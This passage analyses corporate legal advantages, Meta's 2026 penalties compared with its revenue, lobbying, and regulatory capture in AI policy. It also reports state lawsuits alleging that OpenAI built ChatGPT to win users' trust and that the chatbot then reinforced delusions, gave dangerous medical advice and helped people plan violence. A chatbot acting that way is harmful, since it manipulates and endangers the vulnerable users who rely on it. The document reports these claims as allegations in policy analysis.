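*The Injustice of Inequality* (Glaeser, Scheinkman and Shleifer, 2002) traces the subversion of courts and other institutions to the wealthy and politically powerful. Modern companies seldom need to bribe a judge, because they have lawful advantages. For example, a rich company can usually outspend an injured person in court, though another rich company could match its spending.

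A large company also has more at stake in a single case than the person suing it. Suppose 1,000 people have similar claims of $1 million each, and the first ruling will change the company's chance of losing each of the others by ten percentage points. That ruling is worth about $100 million to the company beyond the first award, but the first claimant can gain only $1 million. The legal scholar Marc Galanter explained in 1974 that companies that are often in court can use this difference by settling the cases they expect to lose and fighting the ones they expect to win. As a result, the rulings that guide later judges come disproportionately from cases that favored the companies.

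Delay pushes people who need the money soon into settling for less. The heater company can wait five years for a trial, but the neighbour needs somewhere to live in the meantime. If she accepts $400,000 now instead of holding out for $1 million, the company has cut its liability by 60% without winning in court.

The company also has an advantage with expert witnesses. The neighbour may need a software engineer to explain why the app failed, and her side normally has to pay the engineer in advance. In American federal courts, a judge must decide whether an expert's methods are reliable before a jury hears the evidence. If the company persuades the judge to exclude her only expert, it may win without a trial. In a case about advanced AI, the people who know the system best are likely to work for the developer.

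A rich company can also afford to settle one case after another confidentially, starting with those that would look worst to a jury.

Arbitration clauses can keep disputes away from juries. A customer who accepts the terms of service often agrees to take any complaint to a private arbitrator and not to join a class action. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. The Supreme Court enforced their agreement to arbitrate individually, although California law would have let them join a class action. Few people will spend months pursuing $30, so a company can keep a large sum taken in small amounts from many customers.

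Claimants' lawyers have found ways to use a large company's size against it. Amazon dropped its arbitration requirement for customers in 2021, after lawyers filed more than 75,000 individual demands, each of which could require the company to pay fees. Law firms that represent thousands of victims also share evidence and experts between cases, and they care about precedent as much as the company does. An arbitration clause doesn't normally bind state officials who sue to enforce the law, or people who never accepted it, such as a neighbour.

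Glaeser and Shleifer observe in a footnote that defendants are much less likely to subvert a court when a powerful regulator brings the case than when individual victims do, and Meta's recent losses fit this pattern.

### Meta's penalties compared with its revenue

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and both companies then appealed.

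The other March verdict came in a case brought by New Mexico's attorney general. The jury found that Meta knowingly damaged children's mental health and hid what it knew about child sexual exploitation on Facebook and Instagram. That led to a $375 million penalty. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, improve its age checks and make its products less addictive, as Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports. Meta said it would appeal.

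News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) reports that later that month, a few days into another trial, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories for up to $17.1 billion. In October, a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion in a separate case about misleading statements on privacy and content moderation.

Meta's revenue from July to September was $64.6 billion, or about $700 million a day, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

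| Case | Amount | Time Meta takes to bring in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict, shared with YouTube | $6 million | 12 minutes |
| New Mexico, harm to children | $942 million | 32 hours |
| Settlement with 47 states | Up to $17.1 billion | 24 days |
| New Mexico, misleading statements | $25 billion | 36 days |

Comparing damages with a company's revenue is a poor way to judge whether they will deter it. A company deciding whether to take a precaution should compare the precaution's cost with the damages it would avoid, however much money the rest of the business makes. If one young woman suffered $3 million of harm, she isn't owed more compensation because the company is larger. The $6 million award matters mainly as a sign of what other claimants might win. Ten thousand awards of that size would cost $60 billion, about as much as Meta's profit in 2025.

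The larger penalties did reduce Meta's profit. It recorded a $9.89 billion charge for its settlement with the states, and its operating profit for the quarter fell by 37% to $13 billion. Xinhua reports that the profit would have been about $22.9 billion without the charge. Even so, Meta spent $34.9 billion on capital investment that quarter.

The settlement also changed the product. Smalley (2026), in *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections, pay $17 billion*, reports that Meta agreed to limit users under 18 to two hours a day, block them between midnight and 6 a.m., and hire an independent auditor who can take concerns to the attorneys general. James Speta, a law professor at Northwestern University, told her the restrictions are designed to reduce engagement and that the losses in New Mexico and Los Angeles had probably helped persuade Meta to settle. This is strong evidence that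 liability can affect even one of the world's richest companies. But the time limits and the auditor resemble safety regulation, and public officials negotiated them.

Meta's final payment depends on whether Snap, TikTok and YouTube also accept penalties. This partly addresses the risk that, when states sue one company at a time, teenagers will move to a rival with fewer restrictions.

### Why the $25 billion may shrink

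The second New Mexico case began with Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained data from about 87 million Facebook profiles and used it for advertising in the 2016 election. New Mexico sued in 2021, and in September 2026 the jury found 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its leaders misleading. Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, explain that the jury multiplied those statements by their potential audience in the state to get more than 43 million violations.

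State law allows a penalty of $5,000 for each violation, which would have totaled more than $219 billion. The judge reduced the penalty to $25 billion, or almost $12,000 for every resident of the state. Experts told Knauth and Novak Jones that Meta could argue on appeal that the judge should have counted only people who saw the statements. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thought the calculation counted the same people repeatedly. Meta can also argue that the penalty violates the US Constitution's limits on excessive fines.

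A penalty larger than the harm can make up for a low chance of being caught, but its size should then reflect the harm and the chance of escape. The number of people who might have heard a statement measures neither. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reports that 48 other states signed an $18 billion settlement in August that also released Meta from future liability over Cambridge Analytica. This appears to combine a deal with 47 states and a separate one with Texas. The settlement averages about $375 million a state for all the claims it covered, while New Mexico won $25 billion over misleading statements alone. Either those states accepted too little, New Mexico won too much, or both.

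New Mexico's lawyers had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, arguing that Meta would change only if the sum affected its share price. Meta's shares were up 2% after the judge announced a $25 billion penalty. The rise suggests that the ruling didn't much worry investors, but it doesn't prove that the penalty was trivial, because they might have expected a larger one or a successful appeal.

*'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the judgment against Meta grows by 15% a year until Meta pays. That adds about $3.75 billion in the first year. Suppose an appeal takes two years and the interest is simple. Meta would owe $32.5 billion if it lost. If the court reduced the judgment to $3.45 billion, the most that Meta had said was warranted, it would owe about $4.5 billion with interest. Ignoring legal fees and what the money could earn in the meantime, the appeal would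 be worthwhile if it had more than about a 27% chance of success. High interest therefore discourages only appeals that are unlikely to succeed, and it did not shorten the five years before the verdict.

A fixed statutory penalty can also become too small. The $375 million penalty in New Mexico's other case was imposed under a 1970 consumer protection law. Adjusted for inflation, the penalty would have been about $3 billion, the Associated Press reports. Raúl Torrez, the state's attorney general, said the law had not anticipated companies as large as Meta. He also expected Meta's "army of lawyers and lobbyists" to seek new protections from legislators in Santa Fe and Washington.

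### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

State officials have begun to use the same kind of law against AI developers. On 14 October 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a Platformer article, notes that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and dozens of private cases were already under way.

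OpenAI replied that it has built protections for younger users that many other AI products lack. It pointed to parental controls and break reminders, said no system can be perfect, and called for industry-wide policies. The eight cases show that officials are willing to sue a leading AI company, but none had reached trial by early December, so it was not yet clear whether officials could win.

The coalition of eight states is much smaller than the group of 42 attorneys general who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, but it may grow if the first cases go well. Three of the eight, Arizona, Idaho and Nebraska, had considered the chatbot bills that were easier on companies than Oregon's law, so a lenient bill in a state's legislature doesn't mean its attorney general will be lenient.

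*Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the suits rest on consumer protection laws. These laws let a state seek penalties without proving each user's injury, which removes one of the largest obstacles in an ordinary negligence case. But if a claim depends on deception, a company can reduce its liability by promising less. Suppose the heater company advertises its app as "tested for safety" without testing it. It could avoid a deception claim by running the test or, more cheaply, by deleting the words. A legal claim that the product itself is unfair or dangerous gives the company a better reason to run the test.

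Public enforcement also brings back the risk of political influence that private lawsuits were supposed to avoid. Attorneys general have limited budgets, and most have to win elections. An industry that wants fewer cases can support their opponents or ask legislators to narrow their powers. It would have to do this in many states, unless Congress overrode the states.

### Lobbying and election money

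Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than almost any other company. Its profit was about $60 billion, so it earned the amount it spent on lobbying in roughly four hours.

AI companies and their investors have also put large sums into elections. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict state rules on AI, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included a16z and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Meta set up its own committees and planned to spend $65 million on state races. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

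These sums are small compared with what a change in the law could be worth. If a federal statute reduced the AI industry's expected liability by $1 billion a year, the industry would recover $125 million in less than seven weeks. Companies have difficulty agreeing on how to split the spending, but Stigler conjectured that industries with a few large companies manage this better, and advanced AI is such an industry.

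Spending does not guarantee influence, however. In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere and two other political scientists reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three out of four, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to make legislators less likely to vote as donors wanted. Donors often support politicians who already agree with them. Money may have more effect on details that few voters notice, such as an exemption in a definition, than on a well-publicised vote. The Senate's 99–1 rejection of the ten-year ban on state AI laws, despite heavy lobbying, is consistent with this.

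A legislator who hears opposing arguments from Anthropic and a16z is better informed than one who hears the same position from every company. But rivals who disagree about safety testing may still agree on a liability shield, because it would reduce the damages they all pay.

### Who has the expertise

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in 2025 that AI is unusually open to regulatory capture. The strongest reason to think so may be that officials need expertise that is increasingly found in companies, and refusing donations doesn't remove that need. In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* that about 70% of new American PhDs in AI went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010.

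An agency that wants to understand such models therefore has to compete with the developers for staff, ask them for information, or rely on academics who may need funding or access from the developers. If a company's engineers are the only people who can say whether a safety test is practical, officials will tend to adopt the company's view, so the company can benefit without deceiving anyone.

Other features of AI also make regulatory capture more likely. The technology changes quickly, so rules need frequent revision, and each revision gives the industry a chance to weaken them. Researchers disagree about which precautions work, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a lenient decision from a reasonable one. Governments that see AI as a contest with other countries may want the companies to succeed even without lobbying.

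The AI industry is open to regulatory capture, but most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 thought it had not yet happened in the United States. AI attracts far more attention than cotton dust or truck weights did, and newspapers, parents and artists all have reasons to oppose the companies. Governments can also build expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute employs researchers and tests advanced models, sometimes before release.

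Courts also need expertise, and juries have no technical staff. The companies' control of expertise is therefore a weak argument for replacing regulators with lawsuits. If anything, it is a reason to pay for independent experts whom both regulators and courts could use.

### The dispute over Anthropic's plan

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a law for the companies that build the most advanced AI. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. The law would let the government block risky training, and it might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios (December 2026).

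There is a reasonable case for Sacks's suspicion. An established company can gain from costly requirements that smaller rivals struggle to afford. Anthropic could also expect to influence the details of the rules, since any agency would need advice from people who have built such systems. It has spent money on elections to promote safety rules. A company can sincerely believe in a rule that also hurts its competitors.

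Amodei's defenders can reply that the plan would burden Anthropic first. A law limited to the most advanced systems would have little effect on a start-up with a small model. The waiting period would delay the leading companies and let rivals catch up, so a leader that wanted only to protect its position would be unlikely to request it. Evaluators working inside the companies would also reduce the companies' control over information, which greatly weakened both regulators and lawsuits in DuPont's case. If self-interest discredits Amodei's argument, it also counts against the argument of Sacks, who is a technology investor.

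The charge is premature by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because Congress has not passed the plan and so no policy has moved away from the public interest. Critics could at most show an attempt at capture at this stage, and they would need evidence that Anthropic wanted provisions that served the company at the public's expense. But the suspicion is useful if it leads legislators to examine who would choose the evaluators, how a company would come under the law, and whether the threshold would rise as ordinary models improved.

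They should also ask whether passing the outside tests would give a developer a defence in court. If it would, Anthropic would have helped design both its own regulator and its own liability shield. If victims kept their existing claims, a developer that won over its evaluators could still have to pay damages when its system hurt someone.
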